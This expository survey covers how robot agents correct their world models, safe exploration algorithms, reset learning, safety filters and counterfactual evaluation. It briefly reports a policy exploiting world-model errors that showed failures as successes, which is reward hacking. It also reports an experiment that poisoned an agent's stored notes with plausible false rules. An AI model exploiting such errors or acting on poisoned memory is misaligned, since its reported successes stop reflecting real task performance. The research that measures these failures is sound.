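The kind of data affected predictions of missed grasps much more than the amount did. With the same amount of data, play data reduced the error on missed grasps by about 18% but hardly changed the predictions of successes. Five times as much play data reduced the error on missed grasps by only another 3%.

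The corrections carried over to new objects. As Yin and colleagues added more kinds of objects to the training data, the model's error on fruit absent from that data fell from 0.099 to 0.071. Its predicted success rates for 18 policies also had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. But variety alone was not enough. A model trained instead on data from people playing freely with the objects gave the worst forecasts of the policies' success, perhaps because people handle objects so differently from the policies.

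A policy can also practise inside the corrected model, which raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. Practice inside a model trained on demonstrations helped less, and sometimes lowered the real robot's success, because the policy learned to exploit failures that the model showed as successes.

PlayWorld still makes errors, especially in long rollouts, and Yin and colleagues tested it only in a controlled laboratory. PlayWorld's method is also far too slow to help a robot arm that dropped a cup a minute ago. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues describe *fast weights*, a small part of a network that changes during a task while the rest stays fixed. The agent can reset these weights afterwards, which limits the damage from a bad update.

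### Corrections to physical estimates

*System identification* means estimating physical quantities from a machine's behaviour. Huang and colleagues describe an early version for learned robot control that inferred the parameters of the robot's dynamics from its recent states and actions, then passed these estimates to a single policy that could use them to adjust its actions.

This can work after a single measurement. Suppose the arm expects the cup to weigh 0.3 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, and the wrist sensor measures 0.6 kg with a standard deviation of 0.05 kg. The best estimate weights each number by one over its variance, here 100 and 400:

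(100 × 0.3 + 400 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.54 kg

The new standard deviation is 0.045 kg. With a typical friction coefficient of 0.5, a cup of this mass needs a grip of 5.3 newtons, which explains why it slipped at 5. The new mass estimate also improves the arm's predictions for pouring from the cup or carrying it quickly, neither of which it has tried.

However, the estimate doesn't apply to the next cup, and an error in it spreads just as widely as a correct value. If the cup was really slippery but the software treats friction as known, it will explain the slip by raising the mass, and its forecasts for pouring and carrying will get worse. The same happens if the real cause isn't among the quantities the software can adjust, such as a sticky patch on the table. Later methods infer a set of unnamed numbers from recent experience. These can capture effects that nobody listed, but a person can't easily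 check them. (The Gaussian process that corrected the damaged walking robot's predictions didn't name a physical cause either.)

### Rules written after a surprise

Language models that plan for a robot usually have fixed weights, but they can read notes. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, built a system called WorldMind that writes such notes from its prediction errors. At each step in a simulated household, it does the following:

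1. The language model chooses an action and describes the result it expects.
2. The simulator executes the action, and the model summarises the true new state in words.
3. A separate prompt checks whether the prediction directly contradicts the summary, and ignores minor differences.
4. If it does, another prompt looks for the cause and writes a rule.

For example, the agent may predict that it can put an object into a container on the other side of the room. When the simulator rejects the action, the agent writes a rule that it has to go to the container first. WorldMind also summarises each successful run as a general procedure. Before a new task, it retrieves the two most relevant notes.

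WorldMind succeeded more often than the same language model without notes. With GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate rose from 41.2% to 49.2% on EB-ALFRED, one of the benchmarks used to test VEGAS, and from 41.6% to 50.8% on a similar benchmark called EB-Habitat. With a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate on EB-ALFRED rose only from 75.2% to 76.0%, or two more tasks out of 250.

The rules did not account for most of this. Ren and colleagues tested two language models on two benchmarks, and in all four cases summaries of successes alone gave a higher success rate than rules from prediction errors alone, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Yet they write that the rules help more with completing tasks. In one case, rules alone did slightly worse than no notes at all. Using both worked best in every case.

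Text is easy to move between models. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 54.2% of EB-Habitat tasks with notes written by GPT-3.5-turbo, a higher rate than with its own. It is also easy to corrupt. In a separate test with GPT-3.5-turbo, Ren and colleagues changed what the memory contained and measured the average score, with partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Memory | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0 |
| Full records of successful runs | 36.0 |
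| Rules and summaries, without the check for contradictions | 33.9 |
| Rules only, with the check | 46.1 |
| Rules and summaries, with the check | 58.9 |

When the researchers replaced 20% of the stored, unchecked notes with plausible but false rules, the agent's score on the basic tasks fell from 63.0 to 46.7, below the 55.3 of an agent without such memory. Some of that drop could be noise, because changing only the order of the tasks produced scores from 53.3 to 73.3.

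Even correct notes can lower an agent's success rate. The rate fell from 46.8% with 20 notes in memory to 43.2% with 30. Ren and colleagues found that very specific notes from similar tasks had crowded out more useful general ones, and retrieving three notes at a time restored the rate to 46.8%. They also list overly general rules among the causes of the failures they inspected.

WorldMind also had an advantage over a physical robot in these tests, because it checked each prediction against the simulator's true state. A physical robot would have to rely on a fallible judge of outcomes, and could learn a wrong rule if the judge made a mistake.

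### LEXP

LEXP, a system published in October 2026, applies the same idea to a real robot with two arms and three cameras. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to control the robot directly, one movement command at a time, without changing the model's weights. Earlier tests had shown that text could steer the robot's movements quite precisely. For instance, when a person asked for more clearance, the model raised the arm by 12.8 cm.

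The researchers compared three versions on 12 tasks, such as picking up a key, standing up a fallen bottle and sorting rubbish from toiletries. Each version had three trials per task, with up to 100 decisions per trial, and people judged the results against fixed criteria:

| Version | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Current observations only | 2 of 36 (5.6%) |
| With interaction history | 19 of 36 (52.8%) |
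| LEXP, with extracted lessons and a planner | 23 of 36 (63.9%) |

The interaction history contains earlier images and commands, along with each command's intended and actual effects. Without it, the model has no record that it has already missed the key twice on the same side. The improvement from 2 to 19 successes is far too large to be luck.

LEXP adds a planner that divides the task into steps and a module that turns experience into lessons. Each lesson records what happened, when the finding applies, which later decisions it could inform and what the evidence doesn't establish. It also has a field for unresolved explanations, so the agent can record that a cup slipped without deciding whether it was heavy or slippery. New evidence can replace an old lesson, and current observations take precedence over lessons that conflict with them.

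In one series of attempts, the robot had to move bread with tongs whose tips were hard to see. On the first attempt, the robot took 333 seconds to start a movement that gave it a better view. It stored a lesson about this, and in the next two attempts it moved a camera for the same purpose after 88 and 83 seconds.

The further improvement from 19 to 23 successes is much less certain. If the true success rates were 53% and 64%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 300 trials of each version. The net gain of four successes came from three tasks: moving the bread, sorting the items, and finding a sheet of stickers in a set of drawers. On the other nine tasks, both versions succeeded in 16 of 27 trials. Neither version succeeded at sweeping up debris or folding a towel.

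Zeng and colleagues used the same three tasks to separate the effects of the planner and the lessons:

| Version | Successful trials | Completed subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction history alone | 3 of 9 | 13 of 27 |
| LEXP without the planner | 4 of 9 | 16 of 27 |
| LEXP without stored lessons | 3 of 9 | 12 of 27 |
| Full LEXP | 7 of 9 | 24 of 27 |

The lessons seem to help mainly when combined with the planner, perhaps because the planner identifies the current step, making it clearer which lessons apply. But the evidence comes from nine trials per version, on tasks where LEXP had already done well.

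Not every model benefited from memory. The researchers tried three models on picking up a cable tie, a key and a small hex key, then ran all three with interaction history on the full set of tasks:

| Model | Small objects, no history | Small objects, with history | All 12 tasks, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 19 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 11 of 36 |
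| Sol 5.6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 36 |

Sol 5.6 received the same kind of record and never succeeded with it. A history of failed attempts helps only a model that can work out what to change and then change it.

RobotUse stores its lessons in a *playbook*, which a language model revises between attempts. After failures in simulation, for example, the model added a definition of "in front of" from the robot's point of view and an instruction to check the original stack before declaring an unstacking task finished. Over three rounds of revision, success rose from 19 to 22 of 40 tasks. The increase could be due to chance, and it was measured on the same 40 tasks that the lessons came from.

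On a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues let RobotUse revise its playbook until it first put a cube in a tray. It then stacked two cubes on its first attempt and needed two attempts to press a button. The researchers froze the playbook after each first success, and RobotUse then succeeded in all 25 test trials of each task. The researchers compared RobotUse with other robot policies but not with a version of itself without the playbook, so the results don't show how much the playbook's lessons contributed.

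### When the physics changes

Corrections matter most when a plan that used to work stops working. *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, August 2026), the Physics Adaptation via Code Evolution benchmark, tests agents in this situation. (It is unrelated to Ly and Le's benchmark of the same short name.) The agent writes a program that builds and controls a structure, such as a bridge that a vehicle has to cross, in a two-dimensional physics simulator. It starts with a working program, which fails when the physics changes, perhaps with stronger gravity or weaker joints.

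Each of the 36 tasks has four changes, which makes 144 changed environments, and the researchers confirmed that each environment has a solution. The agent gets 20 attempts. It knows which quantities might have changed, but not which did. After each attempt, the simulator returns a score and a diagnosis, for example that a certain joint broke at step 42 because the torque exceeded its limit by 35%.

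Zhan and colleagues compared plain retrying with ten methods that are supposed to learn from experience. They used three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Every method, including plain retrying, received the simulator's feedback. An environment counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded. These are the results for plain retrying and five of the other methods:

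| What the agent does | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrying | 11.5% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| Writes a diagnosis after each failed attempt (Reflexion) | 19.5% | 26.6% | 35.9% |
| Builds up a playbook (ACE) | 15.5% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| Searches a tree of revisions (Tree of Thoughts) | 23.4% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| Retrains some weights on its better attempts (SEAL) | 10.4% | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Criticises and revises its program before testing it (Self-Refine) | 6.2% | 3.1% | 7.1% |

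Reflecting on the simulator's feedback worked better than plain retrying with all three models. With the largest, the lead was only about five environments, which could be luck, but the benefit is likely real because it appeared at every model size.

Self-Refine also uses reflection, but it revises a program up to five times before the simulator runs it. With the largest model, it solved less than a quarter as many environments as plain retrying did. Zhan and colleagues suggest that errors build up when intermediate revisions aren't checked. WorldMind's poor results without its check for contradictions are consistent with this explanation.

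Tree search was the best method for the smallest model, but with the largest model it did much worse than plain retrying. It keeps three programs and tries two revisions of each, so 20 attempts allow only two or three rounds of improvement. In half of its failed runs, the score never rose above zero.

ACE's playbook helped the two smaller models but made the largest perform worse. ACE tends to retrieve the highest-scoring early attempts, which keeps the agent close to its first moderately successful design. On two occasions in one run, it submitted the same program twice in a row. With the largest model, SEAL and two other methods that update weights also did worse than plain retrying, probably because 20 attempts provide very little training data.

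### Why knowing the change was not enough

An agent in this benchmark has to find out what changed and then design something that works under the new conditions. To separate these two tasks, Zhan and colleagues told the agent which quantities had changed and their exact new values in about 48 of the environments. Estimating the physical parameters could at best give the agent this same information.

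Revealing the hidden values raised the smallest model's success with plain retrying from 1.6% to 10.0%, but the largest model's success fell from 17.0% to 9.8%. The best result was 17.9% with the values hidden and 14.6% with them revealed. Zhan and colleagues conclude that redesign is harder for these models than working out what changed.

Learning the correct value of a physical quantity doesn't give an agent a new plan. An agent that knows gravity has doubled still has to design a bridge that can stand under it, and many agents kept adjusting the old design instead. In 41% of the failed runs with plain retrying, the last few programs were nearly identical and the score had stopped improving. Similarly, a robot arm may know the exact weight of a cup that its gripper can't hold. It then needs a different kind of plan, such as sliding the cup to the edge of the table and supporting it from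 below.

The evidence is weak, though. The difference between 17.9% and 14.6% is only one or two environments, so the test shows no sign of a benefit but can't rule one out. The simulator's diagnoses were detailed and may already have given the agents much of what the exact values would add. In another comparison on the same two types of task, the paper reports a 40.9% success rate for the largest model with plain retrying and hidden values, which is hard to reconcile with 17.0%.

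Stronger models do better with plain retrying. On the 24 environments about structures that have to stay standing, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a version more than twice as large both solved 37.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.8%, and GPT-5.5 solved 66.7%. GPT-5.5 solved only 36.4% with five attempts instead of 20, so it made good use of the additional feedback.

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the study, but it is older than GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot in LEXP, so the best current models would probably do better. Zhan and colleagues tested the larger models only with plain retrying, so it is still unknown whether a model that is better at redesign would benefit from knowing the exact change.

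## Exploring without crossing a safety limit

Safe exploration is difficult because an agent learns the most from new experience in situations where it is worst at predicting harm. For example, a robot arm learns from pushing an unfamiliar box because it can't predict the result, but for the same reason it can't rule out that the box will slide off the table.

People usually explore risky tasks in small steps. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. The novice spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it straight down again, and practises steering so low that it would still land safely if the engine stopped. Algorithms for safe exploration likewise start from behaviour known to be safe, use the resulting data to extend it a little, and keep a way to return to safety.

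### Rewards, costs and a budget

Subtracting a penalty from the reward is a poor way to set a safety limit. Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 for grasping the cup and loses 0.2 for hitting the box. A route that always hits the box but raises the success rate from 60% to 90% then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 instead of 0.6, so the arm will hit the box every time.

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm separate from reward. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, apart from chance. The constrained version returns two numbers after every action, a reward and a cost, which might be the force with which the arm hits something. Let J_r(π) be the expected sum of discounted rewards under a policy π, and J_c(π) the same sum for costs. The agent has to

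maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the safety budget.

Standard algorithms for this problem aim to meet the limit at the end of training and may exceed it during training. Safe exploration requires the agent to meet the limit in every episode, including the first, though it may perform badly while it learns. If πₙ is the policy the agent uses in episode n, then J_c(πₙ) ≤ d must hold for every n.

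### Why the agent can't start from nothing

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't reliably stay within a safety limit while exploring. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) points out that such an agent could find out which actions are dangerous only by trying them. Every method therefore starts with some prior knowledge, such as a simulator with a known maximum error or recordings of safe operation.

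The agent also needs to infer something about actions it hasn't tried. It collects data only where it already knows it is safe, so its safe region can't grow unless those data also reduce its uncertainty outside the region. Yang and colleagues prove this and conclude that some assumption of continuity is necessary. The usual one is *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that a small change in the state or action changes the result by at most L times as much, where L is a constant.

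Suppose a 2 cm push moved the box 2 cm, and the table's edge is 4 cm away. If L = 1.5, a 3 cm push will move the box between 0.5 and 3.5 cm, so the arm can safely try it. If the arm can assume only that L is at most 4, the box might move 6 cm, so the arm can't safely try the push. A small L is hard to justify when contact is involved, because a box that sticks and then suddenly slips, or a cup that tips past its balance point, can respond very differently to two nearly identical pushes.

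### SOOPER

In January 2026, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduced SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy which is safe but not very good. This policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. SOOPER learns a better policy and keeps the cautious one as a fallback:

1. It fits a world model to all the data so far. For every state and action, the model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ. Any model whose predictions stay within βσ of μ counts as plausible, where β sets how wide the range is.
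2. For a given state s and action a, it makes a pessimistic estimate Q(s, a) of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy from there on.
3. During an episode, it adds up the discounted cost so far, C. Before each action it checks whether C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d. If so, it executes the learned policy's action. If not, it executes the fallback policy's action.
4. After the episode, it updates the world model, trains the learned policy inside that model, and starts again.

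Ideally, Q would be the expected cost in the worst plausible model, but finding that model takes too much computation. SOOPER instead predicts costs with μ and adds a penalty proportional to σ at every step, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected cost.

Suppose the arm's cost is the force of any contact with the box, in newtons, with d = 5 and γ = 0.9. The arm touches nothing at step 0, then brushes the box with 2 newtons at step 1 and 1 newton at step 2:

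| Step t | Cost so far, C | Q for the proposed action | C + γᵗQ | Policy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | Learned |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.70 | Learned |
| 2 | 1.80 | 3.5 | 4.64 | Learned |
| 3 | 2.61 | 4.0 | 5.53 | Fallback |

The arm switches when it has used only about half its budget, because retreating may also involve some contact. The check at step 2 had already counted the contact from both that action and the fallback policy after it, so the arm could take the action and still retreat within its budget.

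Now suppose that the final estimate of 4.0 consisted of a predicted cost of 1.0 and an uncertainty penalty of 3.0. If further episodes reduce the penalty to 2.0, the total at step 3 becomes 2.61 + 0.729 × 3.0 = 4.80, and the arm may continue. The total falls because the extra episodes reduce uncertainty about the action; the budget and the predicted cost stay the same.

The learned policy can try dangerous actions inside the world model, where they do no harm. An imagined rollout ends as soon as the check would trigger the fallback policy, and the learned policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would go on to earn. The learned policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more reward on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps enlarge the set of policies that pass the check. Without this bonus, the agent might settle for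 the best policy it can already show to be safe, even if a better one lies just outside that set.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller sent commands 60 times a second and had to cope with delays in steering and position tracking. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. They repeated the training with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward, and measurements showed that it stayed within the safety limit throughout training. SOOPER also met its limits in five simulated tasks where the physics differed from the physics the fallback policy was trained on.

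Five training runs are too few to show that violations are rare. Even if 45% of such runs went over the limit, five in a row would stay within it about 5% of the time. The proof is stronger support, but it requires the true environment to be among the plausible models. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from how much the models in an ensemble disagree, and those models can all be wrong in the same way.

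### Safety in every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, or SBSRL, dates from May 2026 and has several of the same researchers behind it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid adding a penalty at every step, which can make an agent more cautious than it needs to be. SBSRL draws M complete models of the environment and accepts a policy only if

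J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model fₘ

The margin Δ covers the difference between the real environment and the closest sample. If a policy produces forces of 2, 3 and 6 newtons in three sampled models, with d = 5 and Δ = 0.5, SBSRL rejects it because of the third model, although the average is 3.7. In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks.

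The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the truth. If a single sample is close with probability q, the number needed for a failure probability of at most δ is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q)

The proof's lower bound on q shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If a sample has a 50% chance of being close for each quantity, then with three quantities q is 12.5%, and 23 samples are enough for δ = 0.05. With 45 quantities, the formula gives about 100 trillion samples.

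Vignola and colleagues also used a race car, whose observations contained 45 numbers, so they replaced the sampled models with an ensemble of neural networks. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the limit allowed some contact with the tyres. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its limit. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. These results are encouraging, but the proof covers Gaussian process models, not neural network ensembles.

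Unlike SOOPER, SBSRL requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, and it stops learning when no safe policy can. The final policy is then close to the best one that the agent could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. A car that starts out passing a tyre on the left may never learn to pass it on the right, even if that is faster, because the routes in between hit the tyre.

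### How far the safe region can grow

Yang and colleagues asked in February 2026 how large a safe region an agent can ever reach through exploration. The region consists of state-action pairs in which the state is within the safety limit and the agent can stay in the region from every next state that is possible under the model.

The method alternates between finding the largest region that is safe under the current model and using data from that region to rule out some of the model's predictions. The agent can observe what happens inside the region, while outside it the method removes predictions that would violate Lipschitz continuity. A better model allows a larger region, which provides more data. The process ends at an *equilibrium*, where the region can't grow without a better model and the model can't improve without a larger region.

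This equilibrium may leave out much of what is truly safe. Yang and colleagues simulated an object that moves along a line while the agent controls its acceleration. The true value of L was 1.73, and they varied the value that the agent assumed:

| Assumed L | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the truly safe region found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
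| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

An assumed L that was 10% too high only slowed exploration, but one that was 16% too high stopped it almost at once. Prior knowledge had a similar threshold. When the agent began with exact knowledge of a small area around the resting point, it eventually found the whole safe region, but with a somewhat smaller area it found less than 1%. These sharp thresholds may be partly due to the coarse grid of positions and speeds. In a pendulum task, the agent found only about half of the safe region at the standard settings, possibly in part because the algorithm approximates the step that improves the model.

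The three guarantees rest on different assumptions:

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Expected cost within the budget in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | The fallback policy is safe in every model that is plausible at the start. The plausible models include the true one. The noise is Gaussian, and the environment is smooth, with known limits on how quickly it changes. |
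| SBSRL | The same, with probability at least 1 − 2δ | At least one policy is safe, with room to spare, in every model that is plausible at the start. The noise is Gaussian, the prior model's error has a known limit, and there are enough samples. |
| Equilibrium method | No violation at any step | Nothing happens by chance. The prior model allows for the true result of every action and gives a safe region to start from. The assumed L is at least the true one. |

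All three proofs also assume that the agent observes the full state, which an arm looking at a half-hidden cup does not.

### Why a limit on expected cost allows a disaster

SOOPER and SBSRL limit the average cost a policy would incur over many episodes. With a budget of 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode is acceptable, and so is one that incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest. If 1 is a scratch on the table and 100 is a broken arm, few owners would consider these policies equally safe.

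A designer can make the budget stricter by assigning disasters a very high cost. If a disaster costs 1,000 and the budget is 1, its probability can be at most 0.1% per episode, ignoring discounting. But over 1,000 independent episodes at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Discounting weakens the limit further. At γ = 0.99, a disaster after 200 steps has a discounted cost of only 134, so the budget allows a probability of 0.75%.

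*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how averages can mislead. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the safe route averages 80.

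The figure of 89 is an average across many robots that each make one trip. A single robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. On average, it makes 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both list limits on individual states as future work. Such a limit, like the equilibrium method's, would apply at every moment of an episode instead of to the average total.

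### Being able to return

Some actions are dangerous because the agent can't undo them, regardless of how much immediate harm they do. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that this is rarely true of physical systems. For example, a helicopter can't recover from a crash on its own.

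They therefore define safety as the ability to return. Suppose the agent explores with a policy π until someone recalls it at time T, then switches to a return policy. Exploration is safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to its home state) ≥ p

where p is a level the designer chooses, such as 0.95. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which model of the world is correct.

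Whether a state is safe can depend on how often the agent visits it, so labeling each state safe or forbidden may not be enough. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling each time it crosses a ledge and must have at least a 95% chance of surviving, it can cross five times but not six.

A robot also needs to know which way back is safe, not just that one exists. Suppose a door locks behind it, leaving two exits, one of which leads to a staircase it would fall down. The other exit is safe, but if the robot can't tell them apart, it has only a 50% chance of choosing the right one.

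Planning with the average of the plausible models can fail too. Suppose a button that reopens the door either always works or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each press works half the time, so ten presses would almost certainly open the door, but the robot's real chance is still 50%.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every problem. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute, so it never accepts an unsafe policy but may reject safe ones. In tests that included a simulated exploration of Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods, which were liable to get stuck.

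The designer needs to choose the home state with some care. A robot that must be able to restore everything exactly could never pour coffee or cut an apple, so the designer has to decide which changes matter, such as the robot breaking down or the cup breaking.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that push unknown objects, which is close to the problem of the box and the cup. The robot tries a new state only if that state, and every other state it might reach by chance on the way, is within the safety limit and allows a safe return. It learns the limits by measuring how safe nearby states are, much as the arm could start with small pushes. However, the method requires the probabilities of different movements to be known in advance, and the version for continuous states, which most real tasks require, does not guarantee a safe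 return.

### Learning to reset

An agent that can put things back as they were can practise without a person resetting the scene after each attempt. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes an early system of this kind, *Leave No Trace*, which learns one policy for doing the task and another for undoing it. The system abandons an attempt when it predicts that the result would be irreversible. Another system, PAINT, learns to recognise irreversible states and asks for help only when it needs to. Some tasks can also reset one another, as when a robot puts an object in a bowl and then takes it out. With a set of such tasks, one robot hand practised for more than 60 hours without a human reset.

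A learned reset doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent is still learning how to reset while it practises. It may also need to see some irreversible states before it can recognise them.

*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang et al., 2026) tested how the frequency of scene resets affects vision-language-action models in 16 simulated tasks, such as putting an object on a plate. When the simulator reset the scene before every task, two models each had a success rate of 65%. With a reset every 4 tasks, their success rates were 37% and 25%, and with a reset every 32 tasks, 0% and 2%. Objects gradually spread out until some were beyond the robot's reach, and the robot could then learn nothing from tasks involving them.

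Returning the arm to its usual starting position between tasks helped and needs no human work. Training the model to put objects back did no better than resets at fixed intervals, probably because putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, and the robot can push it out of reach while practising. A simple programmed rule that reset the scene whenever an object fell off the table or out of reach, combined with a reset every 32 tasks, raised success from 14% to 64%. It was also the best method when every method had the same total number of resets.

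Outside a simulator, a person would have to do these resets. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets a limit on human help, and training ends when the agent reaches that limit.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot executes it, and replaces the action if it could lead out of the safe region. This lets the robot use any policy, including one that is still learning. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, give a common version:

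execute the proposed action a if Q(z, a) > ε; otherwise execute the action with the highest Q

Here z describes the current situation and ε is a threshold. Q, which earlier stood for a cost, is the smallest safety margin the robot would have from now on if it took action a and then did its best to stay safe.

For the arm, the margin could be the distance between the box and the edge of the table. Suppose Q is 1 cm for a fast push, 4 cm for a slow one and 6 cm for letting go, with ε = 2 cm. If the policy proposes the fast push, the filter makes the arm let go. The filter would have allowed the slow push, but it always substitutes the safest action, which is one reason filters can prevent a robot from finishing its task. Q has to account for future motion as well as the current distance, because a box 5 cm from the edge may already be sliding too fast to stop.

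A filter can also use a fixed backup policy, such as braking. It allows an action only if braking afterwards would still prevent a collision. Otherwise, the robot brakes, and it can keep braking until it stops. With perfect information about where braking works, and no random disturbances, such a filter would never let the robot crash.

### When the safe region comes from images

Robots often have to learn the safe region from camera images, which may lack the information needed to tell whether a state is safe. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a normal camera and an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the normal camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

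In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. A world model that used only images put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once.

Training can make up for some of the missing information. Kim and colleagues trained a world model to reproduce infrared images from normal ones, then ran the filter with only the normal camera. The filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, apparently because the model had learned that lifting prevents overheating. But it still couldn't measure the temperature, so it often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

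For the bottle, conformal prediction set a stricter threshold. The arm then spilled rice from a full bottle in 14% of trials, with or without a touch sensor. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of movements and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

The network that compresses images for a world model may discard a hazard that is clearly visible. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a block in a random position. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. A safety filter that used the world model's compressed description gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

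Mootz and colleagues had set this filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and it still met that target in the test, accepting 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most dangers came from the walls, which never moved.

They compared this filter with one that was part of a world model also trained on safety labels, and with one that had its own image network trained only on those labels. All the filters worked with the same planner:

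| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a wall collision | Runs ending in a block collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's description | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

(The share of goals reached covers only runs in which the block didn't cut off the goal. The refusals come from a separate test on recorded actions, for which the safety network used a slightly different classifier.)

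The separate network prevented most collisions, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did with no filter. It allowed more wall collisions than the other two filters, partly because those filters often stopped the ball altogether. The 2% target applies to each dangerous action, so if a planner proposed 50 of them and the filter's errors were independent, at least one would get through 64% of the time. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold using random actions, so the target may not hold for the actions a planner chooses.

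A filter can also have all the information it needs and still mispredict an action's consequences. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in a learned world model carry over into the safety values computed from it, and that uncertainty measures may not reveal these errors. One response is to choose actions that would stay safe even if the predictions were somewhat wrong. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), planning for such errors made a filter safer in a simulated task where the robot could see only part of the scene.

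## What observed outcomes cannot establish

A robot arm that has tested its plans, judged the results and corrected its model still has only a finite record of what happened when it acted. More trials fill only some of the gaps this record leaves.

### Plans the agent didn't choose

Suppose half the boxes that the arm meets are low and half are tall, and that its two plans for getting the cup really work this often:

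| | Reach over the box | Move the box first |
|---|---|---|
| Low box | 90% | 95% |
| Tall box | 20% | 70% |

Suppose a robot arm can either reach over a box or move it, and moving it works better for both low and tall boxes. If the arm always reaches over low boxes and moves tall ones, its record could show a 90% success rate for reaching and 70% for moving, which makes reaching look better. Because the arm tried the two plans on different boxes, the record doesn't show how the other plan would have worked on the same box.

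If nobody can put the scene back for a second try, the best remedy is for the arm to choose at random now and then. Say it tosses a coin between the plans in one attempt out of ten and otherwise follows its habit. It then uses the habitual plan with a probability of 0.95 and the other with a probability of 0.05. If it records that probability each time, it can estimate how well a plan would do on all boxes:

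estimated success rate = (1/n) × Σ (result / probability of the choice)

Here n is the total number of attempts, the result is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the sum covers only the attempts that used the plan. In 1,000 typical attempts, the arm moves about 25 low boxes with 23.75 successes and 475 tall ones with 332.5. The estimate for moving is (23.75/0.05 + 332.5/0.95)/1,000 = 82.5%, which is how often moving would work if the arm always moved the box. The same calculation gives 55% for reaching. The raw success rates in this record are still 71% for moving and 87% for reaching.

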